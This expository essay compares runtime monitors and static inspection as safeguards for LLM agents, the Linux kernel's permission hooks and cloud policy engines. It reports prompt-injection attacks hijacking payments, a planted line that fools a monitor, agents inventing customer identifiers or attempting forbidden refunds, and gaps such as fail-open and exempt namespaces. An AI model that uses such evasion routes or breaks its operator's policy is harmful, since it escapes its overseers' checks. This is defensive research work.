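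These false alarms have a different cause from those of static tools, which often come from paths that no run could take. In the Java studies, the program did what the monitor reported, but the rule was a poor guide to harm. For example, a program may close a type of output stream for which closing has no effect. The programmer may have misunderstood the library, but the call does no damage. A more accurate monitor would not help, because the fault is in the rule. A shop's refund limit should be a better guide to harm than a general rule about Java, because it states something the shop wants, but only if someone writes it correctly.

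Monitoring also slowed the tests, with an average overhead of under 4.3× in the original study and 7.4× in the follow-up. Java monitors have to process huge numbers of small events, such as each step through a list. An agent makes far fewer tool calls, and usually spends much longer generating each one than a monitor needs to check it. ContrAgent added about 0.16 milliseconds per call on a laptop.

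### Monitors for agents

The strongest results for agents come from rules about the order of actions. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a monitor called Agent-C and tested it on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated retail and airline customers. One retail rule requires the agent to identify a customer before doing anything else. A check that examines each call in isolation can't enforce this rule, because whether looking up an order is harmful depends on what the agent did before.

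In one test, a customer asked to return a digital camera. An agent protected by DynaGuard, a model-based guardrail, looked up the order and disclosed its details without first identifying the customer. Agent-C's rule allows the lookup only if the agent has already found the customer's account and the order belongs to that account.

Agent-C applies such rules while the model is writing a tool call. It translates them into logic and uses an SMT solver to check whether adding the call to the trace would break any of them. If it would, Agent-C can back up partway through the call and steer an open-weight model away from the forbidden part. Closed-model providers don't expose the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C requests a new call from those models instead.

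A runtime monitor can also check records outside the trace. The retail policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. A simulated customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to PayPal, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make it even though its instructions contained the rule. Agent-C compared the request with the stored order and blocked the refund, and the agent passed the customer to a human.

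With Agent-C, the share of runs that followed the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Part of the gain in completed tasks may come from the scoring, since Kamath and colleagues count a task as completed only if the agent also followed the policy. Agent-C's design should produce perfect compliance, because it withholds every call that fails a rule. The compliance score doesn't measure harms that the rules don't cover.

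Xiao and colleagues compared ContrAgent with two common alternatives on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and healthcare. The procedure permits the customer's request in some tasks and forbids it in others. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
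| Procedure written in the model's instructions | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

Written instructions and the second model made the agent safer mainly by making it refuse too much. ContrAgent avoided nearly all of these excessive refusals. When the team switched to a weaker model, written instructions blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%, because its decisions don't depend on the agent's model. The test suited ContrAgent, though, because SOPBench supplies each procedure as an explicit structure of conditions, which the researchers could compile into rules. Compiling a shop's refund policy from ordinary prose would leave more room for error.

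Generic rules do much worse. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) wrote five rules that could apply to almost any agent. Each requires prior approval for one type of risky action: destroying data, disabling protections, moving money, sending information out, or operating devices and changing settings. The team replayed recorded runs from three benchmarks through MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal logic, instead of running any agents. AgentDojo tests whether instructions planted in material such as emails can hijack an agent. STAC contains 483 attacks built from steps that each look harmless. R-Judge contains 571 records of agents' behavior, each labeled safe or unsafe.

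The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks and 71.8% of the STAC attacks. They flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe R-Judge records, because most of the harm there comes from what the agent writes, such as misinformation, rather than the type of action it takes. The rules also flagged 16.3% of the safe R-Judge records and 29.3% of the AgentDojo runs with no attack. In banking tasks, they flagged 79.2% of the runs with no attack, because making payments is a normal part of a banking agent's work. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that rules with this error rate could help select runs for human review, but should not block actions.

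These false alarms occur mainly because an AgentDojo run contains only one user message, at the start, so the user never has a chance to approve a proposed action. A rule that requires approval therefore flags every risky action, and a list of forbidden keywords would work just as well. τ-bench's instructions require agents to ask before changing anything, and in 52.5% of its recorded runs the user gives permission before the change. The same rules should therefore cause fewer false alarms on agents that ask for approval, but the team could not test detection on τ-bench because it contains no labeled attacks.

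More specific rules helped. A benign banking run and an attack can contain the same three calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. They differ in the recipient, which is a supplier from the account's history in the benign run and an account number found only in a planted email in the attack. A revised payment rule flagged only payments to recipients who were absent from earlier account data. For GPT-4o, this reduced flags on benign banking runs from 44% to 24%, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. That comparison included only 25 benign runs, but the benefit also appeared across 700 benign runs pooled from many models.

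An attacker can exploit a rule that relies on history. The researchers inserted one line into each flagged run to make the attacker's account look like an entry in the account data. The monitor then accepted the recipient in 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged. The researchers fixed this by trusting an account number only if a lookup by the agent had returned it. The planted line then never worked, and the fix did not reduce detection or add false alarms. An attacker who controlled the lookup tool could still deceive the monitor.

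### Blocked actions and finished tasks

Blocking a bad action doesn't mean the agent will then do the job properly. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) examined this in *The Verifier Tax*, testing two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench. In the protected version of the agent, a verifier reviewed each action before it took effect, and the agent could revise rejected actions. The verifier was the same language model with different instructions, so it was a model-based guardrail rather than a monitor derived from a formula.

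With GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of the actions that broke the rules, but the agent completed only 0.6% of tasks without a violation. In most other settings, fewer than 5% of tasks ended both successfully and safely. A single violation makes a whole task unsafe, while an agent that keeps attempting forbidden actions can add several interceptions to the verifier's score.

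The most common violation was inventing an identifier. In one run without a verifier, the customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the zip code 12345. The test environment accepted the invented details, and the agent gained access to an account. A language model reading the proposed call can't easily tell where a name came from, so Sah and colleagues recommend ordinary code that rejects any identifier missing from earlier tool results. A temporal monitor can enforce this rule because it applies to the trace.

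The "tax" in the title is mostly extra computation. The protected agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Their overall completion rates barely changed. GPT-OSS-20B completed 21.2% of retail tasks without the verifier and 21.5% with it, but every task it completed without the verifier involved a violation. Tasks in which the verifier rejected something but no tool reported an error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for tasks with neither problem. The verifier therefore did not cause safe successes to fail, but it mostly failed to make the unsafe ones safe.

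Unusually, the experiment's harness carried out the agent's last proposal anyway after three rejections in one turn, so the verifier's decision did not always take effect. This affected under 1.5% of the protected tasks and hardly changes the totals. Dantas and colleagues, whose survey features the result prominently, caution that it comes from a single study and needs independent replication.

Other studies found that agents can recover from a refusal. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) simulated medical evacuations with a planner that did not take the rules into account. The planner reached a forbidden state in most missions without a monitor and in none with one. Four out of five missions in which the monitor refused an action still ended in a compliant outcome. Agent-C and ContrAgent also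 blocked violations with little or no loss of completed tasks. Those experiments used different models, more precise rules and different feedback after a refusal, so it is unclear which of these matters most. The feedback probably matters a good deal, because an agent has to guess what to do next unless it learns from the refusal, for example, that it must identify the customer first.

### Paths that no run has taken

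Critics of monitoring can point again to the foreign-currency refund that skips the approval step. The 10,000 clean refunds in dollars are no evidence against that fault, because none of them used the faulty code.

Statistics gives only limited support to the case for monitoring. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 3/n. So 10,000 clean refunds would suggest that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 future refunds will break the rule, but only if future requests resemble past ones. An attacker who knows about the foreign-currency fault would violate that assumption by exploiting it in every request.

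Testing more paths before deployment can narrow the gap, but choosing the right ones is hard. Legunsen and colleagues ran more than two million automatically generated tests in their original study. They left such tests out of the follow-up because the earlier ones had revealed few additional bugs.

A better reply is that a blocking monitor checks each request as it arrives, so it doesn't rely on its past record. It checks the first foreign refund like any other and blocks it if it breaks the daily limit, even if nobody foresaw the request or found the faulty code. The objection still applies to a monitor that only records.

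Even a blocking monitor depends on complete mediation, meaning that it must check every relevant action. Schneider notes that a rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending one, some of which may be buried deep in the system. If an agent makes a prohibited payment by a route the monitor misses, the trace shows no violation.

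## The case for using both

People who favor using both methods expect each to cover the other's gaps. For example, the shop could search its code for payment routes that the monitor misses, and use the live logs to confirm that the gateway blocks refunds.

In 2002, a group at IBM tried both methods on the permission checks in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. No model chooses the kernel's actions, but the group had the shop's problem on a larger scale. It had to find out whether every sensitive operation passes a check.

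### The Linux permission checks

Linux Security Modules is a framework that lets administrators choose which security policy Linux enforces. Hooks at many places in the kernel's code call the installed policy module, which decides whether the next operation may go ahead. In *Maintaining the Correctness of the Linux Security Modules Framework*, Jaeger, Zhang and Edwards counted 216 hooks in Linux 2.4.16 and 153 authorization functions that those hooks could call.

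Some earlier designs checked each system call as it entered the kernel. This kept all the checks at a single point, but a program could sometimes swap one file for another after the check and before the kernel used the file. To close this gap, the framework's developers put the hooks next to the operations, so the checks were no longer at a single point. Any kernel function can touch sensitive data, so someone has to establish that each sensitive operation passes the right hook. Jaeger and colleagues thought doing this by hand was impractical.

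An operation counted as sensitive if it read or wrote a field in certain data structures, such as those for files, running processes and network connections.

### Checked and unchecked objects

Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, describe the static method. CQUAL is a tool that lets programmers add their own labels to the types of variables in a C program. The team used two labels, "checked" and "unchecked", with three rules:

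1. Every variable that holds a sensitive object, such as a file, starts as unchecked.
2. A hook that authorizes the object makes it checked.
3. A function that performs a sensitive operation on an object accepts only a checked one.

CQUAL follows each object from function to function and reports a type error if an unchecked object can reach a function that requires a checked one. The kernel is too large to label by hand, so a modified GCC compiler located the sensitive operations and scripts added the labels.

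On Linux 2.4.9, CQUAL reported 524 type errors in four parts of the kernel, most of them false alarms. Many came from functions that only initialize an object or count how many parts of the kernel are using it, neither of which needs permission. Identifying these "safe" functions by hand and excluding them removed about three quarters of the errors.

One report led to the discovery of a real flaw in how the kernel locked files. A program refers to an open file by a number. When a program requested a lock, the kernel looked up the number and ran the hook on the file it found. It then passed the number, rather than the file, to the locking code, which looked up the number again. Between the two lookups, another thread of the same program could attach the number to a different file. The hook would then approve one file and the kernel would lock another, a kind of swap that the hooks' placement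 should have prevented.

The team wrote an exploit, and the framework's developers fixed the flaw. Test runs would probably have missed it. As Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger point out, the number normally keeps referring to the same file, so a benign program would never trigger the flaw.

### Looking for inconsistent runs

The group's runtime tool, Vali, relies on the assumption that developers put most of the hooks in the right places, because it has no written policy to compare the runs with. If an operation usually follows a certain authorization but sometimes happens without it, the exception may be a mistake.

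The team built a version of the kernel that logged system calls, authorizations and sensitive operations, along with the object each operation used. They ran performance tests, a vulnerability scanner, a kernel compilation and some ordinary work on this kernel. Vali then grouped the operations by system call and compared their authorizations.

One inconsistency involved a file's owner, which is Linux's term for the process that receives signals about activity on the file. A program that set the owner directly had to pass two authorizations, a general one for the system call and a specific one for changing owners. A program that removed a lease from the file also reset the file's owner, but passed only the general authorization. The basic CQUAL analysis would have accepted this code, because the file already counted as "checked" after the general authorization.

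Another anomaly was in the call that changes a process's groups. An old 16-bit version of the call lacked the hook that the newer version had. The standard C library no longer offered the old call, so the team had to write an assembly-language program to exploit the gap.

Jaeger and colleagues, whose paper covers both methods, count five significant anomalies, four of which developers fixed as bugs. Edwards and colleagues, who describe only the runtime work, count three fixed bugs and one further anomaly. In that anomaly, the kernel checked permission at every ordinary read but not when a program read a file mapped into its memory, so the program could keep reading after it lost permission. CQUAL flagged the same gap. The framework's developers did not change the code and decided that nobody should map files that need a check at every read.

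Runtime monitoring found five anomalies and static inspection found one new flaw, but these counts don't show that monitoring finds more errors. The team finished the runtime tool first, so the static tool got credit only for errors that hadn't already been found, and the two studies used different versions of the kernel.

The test runs also covered only part of the system. LMBench, the main performance test, runs about 20% of the kernel's code. Vali recorded only one system call in 20, because a full log would have grown faster than the disk could store it. The team noticed no loss of relevant information, since the tests repeat the same calls many times, but sampling could easily miss a rare call. The detailed analysis covered only the file system.

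Vali also produced false alarms. For example, opening a file to read it should require different authorizations from opening it to write to it, so a difference between the two is not a mistake. Someone who knew the kernel well had to write rules to separate out such cases before the remaining inconsistencies were informative.

### Dividing the work

CQUAL can examine the whole source, but someone has to specify which authorization each operation requires, and nobody had written that down for the kernel. Test runs can supply much of this information. Jaeger and colleagues therefore propose using the tools in turn:

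1. Run CQUAL with the two basic labels to find objects that might reach a sensitive operation with no authorization at all. In the file-system layer, this left about 30 of 250 variables for people to examine.
2. Run the kernel under Vali, using tests that cover as much code as possible and programs that try to exploit the remaining type errors. The logs show which authorizations each operation normally receives.
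3. Run CQUAL again with a separate label for each authorization. Deleting a file, for example, requires three authorizations on its directory: to pass through it, to write to it and to remove a file from it. A single "checked" label can't reveal that one of the three is missing.
4. Add any new exploits to the tests and run Vali again.

The shop could divide the work similarly. Its logs might show that large refunds always follow an employee's approval. An engineer could then search the code for any other call that pays out money without approval.

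The team was still writing the scripts for the third step of the proposed procedure when the paper appeared, so the paper gives no count of the extra errors that the full procedure would find. CQUAL also applies each requirement to a whole function, but the code that removes leases needs the owner authorization on only one branch, so someone would have to mark that branch by hand.

### Inferring the requirement from the code

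Later work showed that a static tool can find many of the requirements without any test runs. *PeX* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2019) analyzed the permission checks in Linux 4.18.5, which has almost 16 million lines of code. If a particular call to a function can happen only after a permission check, PeX infers that the check may be meant to protect that function. It then looks for other ways a user's program could reach the function and reports those that skip the check. Like Vali, PeX assumes that developers usually get the checks right, but it compares paths through the code instead of recorded runs. Zhang, Shen and colleagues object to run-based methods because those methods examine too little of the code.

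To compare paths, PeX needs an accurate map of the kernel's function calls. Like an agent's harness, the kernel often selects which function to call while it runs, so the call statement doesn't name the function. PeX identified possible targets for 92% of these calls. On a smaller configuration of the kernel, PeX found 21 errors with its own map but only six with a map made by a rival method.

PeX produced about 2,000 groups of warnings, from which the researchers selected 36 errors to report. Kernel developers confirmed 14 of them. One could have let a program manipulate the kernel's random number generator, which cryptographic software relies on, without the administrator permission that other code paths required. The developers ignored the other 22, in some cases because they believed nobody could exploit them.

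Sometimes PeX had inferred the wrong requirement. When two reports described missing checks on code that reads program files, the developers replied that those checks were meant only for loading firmware and kernel modules. Zhang, Shen and colleagues answered that the checks' names were misleading and that another part of the kernel did use them for other files. Neither inspecting the code nor logging its runs could have shown what the developers intended.

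PeX weakens the argument that a team needs test runs to discover its requirements. But PeX does not test whether a running kernel can take a suspicious path, and it does not produce exploits. The PeX paper suggests both as future work. A run that took the path would also give a skeptical kernel developer a better reason to fix it.

### Programs that carry their own checks

The Linux group passed results between two separate tools. A program rewriter combines the two methods in one mechanism. It changes a program before it runs so that the program can't break a given policy, often by inserting a monitor's checks into the code. The modified compiler did something similar for Vali by inserting a logging call before each sensitive operation.

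Hamlen and colleagues set two conditions for a rewriter. The rewritten program must always obey the policy, and if the original program already obeyed it, the rewritten one must also behave equivalently to the original. The second condition stops the rewriter from replacing every program with one that does nothing.

Under these conditions, a rewriter can enforce some policies that no monitor can. Suppose a directory contains a secret file, and programs can request a list of the directory's contents. The policy requires each program to behave exactly as it would if the file weren't there.

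To detect a violation, a monitor would have to compare the actual run with a hypothetical one. It could run a second copy of the program with the secret file removed from the list, but the two copies might behave equivalently while taking different numbers of steps. If one fell behind, the monitor might have to pause the other indefinitely without ever determining whether the first would catch up.

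A rewriter can avoid the comparison by making the listing operation omit the secret file. A program that would have ignored the file behaves as before, and one that would have reacted to it no longer can, so the rewriter doesn't need to determine which kind it was given.

The shop could use the same idea to prevent replies to one customer from depending on another customer's file. An engineer could limit the lookup tool to the current customer's records, so it wouldn't matter how the model would have used the others. The engineer would also have to limit every other tool that can return customer records, and make each conversation start without text from earlier ones. Inspecting the harness is a good way to check both changes.

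Rewriting has limits too. For example, no rewriter can meet the second condition while enforcing the policy that a program must stop on at least one input.

### Removing checks that can't matter

Static analysis can also make a monitor smaller. Bodden, Lam and Hendren's *Clara* presents a tool that takes a Java program and its monitor, and removes the monitoring it can prove unnecessary.

One of their rules forbids a program from writing to a network connection after closing it, unless the program has reconnected first. A full monitor has to follow every close, reconnection and write. Clara tries to reduce this work with three analyses, starting with the cheapest:

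- **What the program does:** If the program never writes to any connection, it can't break the rule, and Clara removes all the monitoring.
- **Which connection it uses:** If the program closes one connection and writes only to another, Clara stops monitoring both.
- **The order of events:** If the program always finishes writing to a connection before closing it, Clara stops monitoring that connection too.

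The remaining checks form a residual monitor. Clara may stop monitoring an event only if doing so never changes when the monitor reports a violation. For example, it must keep monitoring a reconnection that makes a later write legal, because a monitor that missed it would raise a false alarm. Removing every unnecessary check would require knowing the program's future inputs, so Clara keeps any check that it can't prove unnecessary.

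Clara leaves the runtime check in place on doubtful paths, and the check raises an alarm only if a run actually breaks the rule. This avoids the false alarms that such paths cause in a purely static tool.

In tests on large Java programs, Clara proved in 68% of cases that the program could never break the rule. *Partially evaluating finite-state runtime monitors ahead of time*, the longer account by Bodden, Lam and Hendren, gives the same figure. Clara also removed the slowdown entirely in 65% of the cases where one type of monitor had originally slowed the program.

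The longer paper adds an analysis that looks for code certain to break a rule. The analysis found only one such place, although the monitors reported several violations during the runs. In these tests, static analysis was much better at ruling out violations than at identifying definite ones.

Later tools apply the same approach. *CLARVA* does so for another Java monitoring system, and *Residual Runtime Verification via Reachability Analysis* searches individual functions for paths that the monitor can safely ignore.

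Removing runtime checks that static analysis has proven redundant would speed up an agent only slightly, because monitoring adds so little delay. It is also risky. If the analysis misses a tool that the harness adds at runtime, the developer may remove the check that would have caught the mistake. For most agents, it is probably better to keep the redundant check and use the static proof as extra evidence.

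### Shared blind spots

Inspection and monitoring may miss the same faults, which would limit the benefit of using both. Suppose each misses 30% of the faults in a system. If their misses are independent, only 9% of the faults escape both. If they miss exactly the same faults, 30% still escape, and the second clean result gives the team false confidence.

The Linux tools shared some blind spots. Both used the same kind of compiler analysis to find sensitive operations, and both looked only at the chosen data structures. If the kernel had exposed sensitive data in some other way, neither tool would have detected it. Edwards and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed these structures covered all such access without explicitly validating this.

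An authorization that is missing everywhere causes a similar problem. If the developers had forgotten the owner authorization on every path that changes a file's owner, the logs would be consistent. Vali would derive a requirement that omitted the authorization, and CQUAL would confirm that the code met it. Jaeger and colleagues recognize the danger and expect people to catch such omissions by reading the derived requirements. PeX has the same weakness, because it can infer a requirement only if the check appears somewhere in the code.

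Other blind spots affected only one tool. CQUAL could wrongly treat an object as authorized if the program took it from a field of a larger structure and stored it in a variable already labeled "checked". The team knew of a remedy but hadn't yet implemented it. Vali records the identity of each object, so it could detect this mistake if a test run triggered it. CQUAL, in turn, found the file-locking flaw, which ordinary runs would not trigger.

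The objection is therefore strongest when both methods depend on the same list of what to check. Suppose the shop's engineer leaves the agent's general web-request tool off both the code analysis's list of sensitive tools and the monitor's list of events. The agent could then pay a refund through that tool without approval, and neither method would flag it.

More tests or a more precise analysis won't help if the list stays the same. The shop needs evidence from a source that doesn't depend on the list, such as the payment provider's statement. An employee could match each payment on the statement with an approval or a rule that permits it. The unauthorized refund would match neither, whichever tool made it. The statement would still omit store credit, which the shop would have to check separately.

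## Does a rule in the repository govern the deployed cloud system?

Refund agents are too new to provide much evidence of how often written safeguards fail to take effect, but cloud computing has a longer record. For more than a decade, engineers have described servers, networks and databases in files, which tools such as Terraform turn into requests to a cloud provider. Teams that use this practice, known as infrastructure as code, often also write their safeguards as executable rules, which a policy engine evaluates. Researchers can read these files, deploy the systems they describe and compare the two, so the cloud is probably the largest natural test of whether written safeguards take effect.

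Suppose the shop rents its servers from AWS and wants every server to have a tag naming its environment, such as "production" or "test", so that auditors can tell which servers matter. *An Empirical Study of Policy-as-Code Adoption in Open-Source Software Projects* (Foalem, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) includes a short version of this rule in Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, a widely used policy engine. The rule checks the AWS servers in a list of planned changes and returns an error message for any without an "Env" tag.

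Anyone can check that the rule roughly matches what the shop wants, but its effect on the shop's servers depends on where the shop runs the rule.

### Four places to check one rule

A scanner can read the Terraform files as soon as a developer proposes a change. If the file for a new server has no tags, the developer finds out before the server is created. But the file often contains a variable instead of a value, which may be in a separate file or in the settings of the deployment pipeline. *Demo* (Bhagvanthakur, 2026) presents tfdrift, a tool that runs Terraform on a team's projects to look for unexpected changes. In the test environment, 80% of the projects failed at first because their variable files were missing.

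Kubernetes, which runs applications across a group of machines called a cluster, poses the same problem. Developers usually distribute Kubernetes applications as Helm charts, which are packages of templates with default values. *KubeFence* (Cesarano and Natella, 2025) explains that whoever installs a chart can override the defaults, and that a template can include or omit whole settings depending on the values. A scan of the chart with its defaults is therefore weak evidence about an installation that changes them.

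Checking the deployment plan settles most of these doubts. Before changing anything, Terraform lists every resource it will create, alter or delete, with the variables filled in. Foalem and colleagues run their rule on this plan. Open Policy Agent only reports violations at this point, so the shop also has to set its pipeline to stop when there are any.

Some values still don't exist when Terraform makes the plan. If the shop builds the tag from an identifier that AWS hasn't assigned yet, Terraform leaves the tag out of the part of the plan that the rule reads. The rule then reports a missing tag on a server that will have one. It also raises a false alarm whenever the shop deletes a server, because a deleted server has no planned tags.

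The same rule lets some bad servers through. It checks only that the tag exists, so an empty tag passes. If the shop uses an autoscaling group, which starts and stops servers as demand changes, the plan lists the group but not the servers, and the rule ignores groups. If an engineer starts a server by hand from AWS's website, the rule has no plan to check.

Kubernetes can check a request later, when it reaches the cluster. Every request to create or change something goes to the cluster's API server, which can send it to a policy service, such as Kyverno or Gatekeeper (which evaluates Rego rules), for a decision before acting on it. Kubernetes uses labels where AWS uses tags, so the shop would rewrite its rule to require an "Env" label on each application. The values are final by this point, and the check applies whether the request came from the pipeline or from an engineer typing commands.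 This admission check is an enforcement point, like the gateway in front of the refund tool. But it covers only requests to that cluster, and it doesn't examine what the application does once it is running.

An audit examines what already exists. Gatekeeper periodically compares the objects in a cluster with its rules and lists the violations. AWS Config does a similar job for an AWS account. An audit can find servers that someone started by hand or that are older than the rule, but it can't stop anyone from creating them. A periodic audit can also miss a server that someone starts and deletes between two checks.

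### Rules that report but do not block

A rule can check every request at admission without blocking any. Gatekeeper's *Handling Constraint Violations* describes three settings for requests that break a rule. The default, "deny", rejects the request. With "warn", the cluster accepts the request and displays a message, and with "dryrun" it accepts the request and only records the violation. The documentation's example of a dryrun rule includes the status line "enforced: true" above two recorded violations. An engineer who searched the cluster for that line would wrongly conclude the rule was blocking requests.

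A faulty new rule could block an urgent repair, so Google Cloud's *Auditing using constraints* recommends switching from deny to warn or dryrun when testing new rules or upgrading a platform. If nobody switches back afterward, the rule will keep letting violations through. Kyverno has a similar mode called Audit. In a tutorial from the training company KodeKloud, a rule in this mode requires a label on every new namespace, which is a named section of a cluster. The command to create a namespace called "bad-ns" without the label still succeeds, and Kyverno records the violation in a report.

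One rule can also have different settings at different checkpoints. Gatekeeper's documentation describes how a rule can reject violations in tests before deployment but only warn at admission. If the pipeline blocked an application under such a rule, a developer could still deploy it by sending the request straight to the cluster, which would only return a warning.

Exemptions leave another gap, because Gatekeeper skips the admission check for any namespace that carries a particular label. According to Gatekeeper's *Exempting Namespaces*, an administrator must first specify which namespaces may carry it, by name, prefix or suffix. If the shop allowed the label on every name beginning with "test-", a developer could add it to a namespace called "test-payments", run a live service there and avoid the check. Withdrawing an exemption may not restore the check. Google Cloud's *Exclude namespaces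 from Policy Controller*, which covers a Google product that uses Gatekeeper, warns that the label stays on the namespace after the exemption ends. The namespace presumably remains exempt until someone removes the label by hand, although audits still report its violations.

The policy service can also stop working. Gatekeeper fails open by default, so if the API server can't reach it, requests go through unchecked. Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed* explains that the project expects the audit to find any bad results later. Red Hat's documentation gives the same default and tells administrators to change it if they want to enforce their rules.

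Failing closed, however, can stop a cluster from recovering. If a cluster loses all its machines, including the ones that run Gatekeeper, adding a machine requires Gatekeeper's approval, but Gatekeeper can't run until there is a machine. An administrator can fix this by deleting the configuration entry that makes the API server consult Gatekeeper. Gatekeeper can't block the deletion, because Kubernetes doesn't submit changes to such entries to admission services. Anyone with permission to edit that entry can therefore switch off every Gatekeeper rule at admission.

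Rules that should only report can have the opposite fault. On Repo1, the US Defense Department's code repository, the maintainers of a Kyverno package found that rules in Audit mode could block requests when the policy service failed. They proposed a change that lets requests through in that case.

Code inspection could catch some of these problems if the reviewer read more than the rule. The dryrun setting is in the same file as the Gatekeeper rule it affects. Whether Gatekeeper fails open or closed is set in its installation files, which may belong to another team, and an exemption label may exist only on the live namespace. A simple additional test is to send the cluster a request that breaks the rule and see whether it gets through. One rejected request doesn't show what happens in other namespaces or during an outage, so the shop would have to test those separately.

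### Policy files in public repositories

Foalem and colleagues measured how widely open-source projects use policy-as-code. They searched GitHub for repositories with at least one file that matched a pattern for any of nine tools. For example, a file name ending in ".rego" counted as use of Open Policy Agent, and a settings file containing the word "ConstraintTemplate" counted as use of Gatekeeper. The search found 5,942 repositories, and 399 remained after the researchers removed unpopular and inactive ones.

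Two researchers then classified each project from its description and, where necessary, its code. They classified 147 projects (37%) as documentation, which covers tutorials, workshops and demonstrations, and 127 as toolkits, such as libraries of ready-made rules for others to use. Another 68 were infrastructure projects and 50 were applications. More than two thirds of the projects therefore mainly teach or supply policy-as-code, and may have no deployed system for their rules to govern.

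The study examined adoption and did not test whether any rule was in force. Companies' private repositories may also look quite different. But the study does show that a policy file is poor evidence of a working safeguard, even in an active and fairly popular project.

Scans of infrastructure files have a similar limit. *Exploring Security Practices in Infrastructure as Code* (Verdet, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2023) used Checkov, a static scanner, to check 812 open-source Terraform projects for recommended security settings. The projects followed the advice on restricting access most often and the advice on encrypting stored data least often. But some of these projects may never have run in the cloud, and in others an engineer may have turned on encryption by hand.

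### What running the applications revealed

In *Inside Job*, Bufalino, Martin-Navarro and colleagues (2025) compared the declared network settings of 287 open-source Kubernetes applications from six organizations with how the applications behaved when running. They extracted the settings from each application's Helm chart, then installed the application in an empty cluster and recorded its open ports, the numbered channels on which a program accepts connections. They did this twice because some programs choose a new port number each time they start.

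The chart for Apache Flink, a data-processing program, declares ports 6121, 6123 and 8081. When the researchers ran Flink, it listened on 6123 and 8081 but not on 6121, and it also opened port 43271, which the chart doesn't mention. Kubernetes doesn't enforce the declaration. By default, every application in the cluster can connect to every open port, declared or not.

Undeclared ports can be dangerous. Concourse, a tool for building and testing software, uses them as control channels to the machines that do its work. These channels should be accessible only from within Concourse's main component, but the researchers could reach them from elsewhere in the cluster and use them to run software of their choice.

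In all, the comparison found 634 misconfigurations, and 259 of the 287 applications had at least one.

| Misconfiguration | Number found | What a tool needs to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Open port that the files don't declare | 188 | The running application |
| Declared port that is not open | 67 | The running application |
| Port number that changes at each start | 35 | The running application, started twice |
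| Service that sends traffic to a closed port | 11 | The running application |
| No active network policy | 241 | The files |
| Conflicting labels within an application | 52 | The files |
| Service with another kind of wrong port reference | 24 | The files |
| Direct connection to the host machine's network | 11 | The files |
| Conflicting labels in different applications | 5 | The files of all the applications together |

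A tool could find 301 of the 634 faults, or 47%, only by examining the running application. The other 333 are visible in the files, but 241 of those are the same fault, the lack of an active network policy, which controls which applications may connect to each other. Some developers argued that they weren't responsible for fixing this, because the right policy depends on who installs the application.

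The counts also depend on what the developers intended. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, declares only the ports that other components need, and its own tool generates network policies from them. An undeclared port in its charts is one that Wikimedia meant to keep private. Bufalino and colleagues did not rate how severe the faults were, but the organizations had fixed problems in 30 applications by the time of publication. Running the applications also had limits. About 8% of the initial findings were false alarms, which the researchers removed from the totals, and the method can miss ports that open only in response to traffic.

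The team also tested whether network policies protected the misconfigured ports. With the policies switched on in all 101 charts that included them, other applications could still reach such ports in 18. The paper describes the policies as failing "in most cases", which these counts don't support. In some of the 18 charts, a strict policy covered an application with a direct connection to the host machine's network, where network policies have no effect. Kubernetes also leaves enforcing network policies to a separate plugin. If the plugin doesn't support them, the cluster can accept and store a policy that nothing enforces.

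### Scanners and what they examine

Bufalino and colleagues gave 11 existing security tools a set of charts that contained every type of fault in their study. Six read only files, so they could not have found the mismatches between declared and open ports. They also missed every case of conflicting labels within an application, although the evidence for these was in the files. Most of them check each object separately and never compare, for example, a service with the application it directs traffic to.

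The other five tools had access to the running cluster, but none reported a port mismatch. The researchers read the tools' source code to find out why. Tools that analyze a live cluster typically queried the API server for each application's configuration and did not check which ports the application had actually opened. Two larger security platforms monitored network connections but did not warn about the mismatches. A tool can therefore have access to a live system and still do little more than static inspection.

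Scanners also differ in what they accept as satisfying a rule. *Analyzing and Mitigating (with LLMs) the Security Misconfigurations of Helm Charts* (Minna, Massacci and Tuma, 2024) tests seven tools on 60 popular charts. All seven check that an application has a memory limit, but they accept the text "john" as one. Kubernetes would reject that value, but it would accept a limit too large to have any effect. Checkov requires a network policy but doesn't check that the policy is in the same namespace as the application, so a policy that protects something else will pass. Datree makes the opposite error, warning that an application can access the host machine's files even if its list of shared folders is empty. These results are preliminary and give examples rather than error rates, but they suggest that an organization could make a warning disappear by switching scanners.

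### Changes after deployment

A server can pass every check and later lose its tag. Engineers call a difference between the declared configuration and the deployed one drift. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) describes several causes. An engineer may change a setting by hand in an emergency and forget to update the file. Automatic updates can also alter settings. Sometimes the cloud provider fails to apply a setting even though Terraform reports success.

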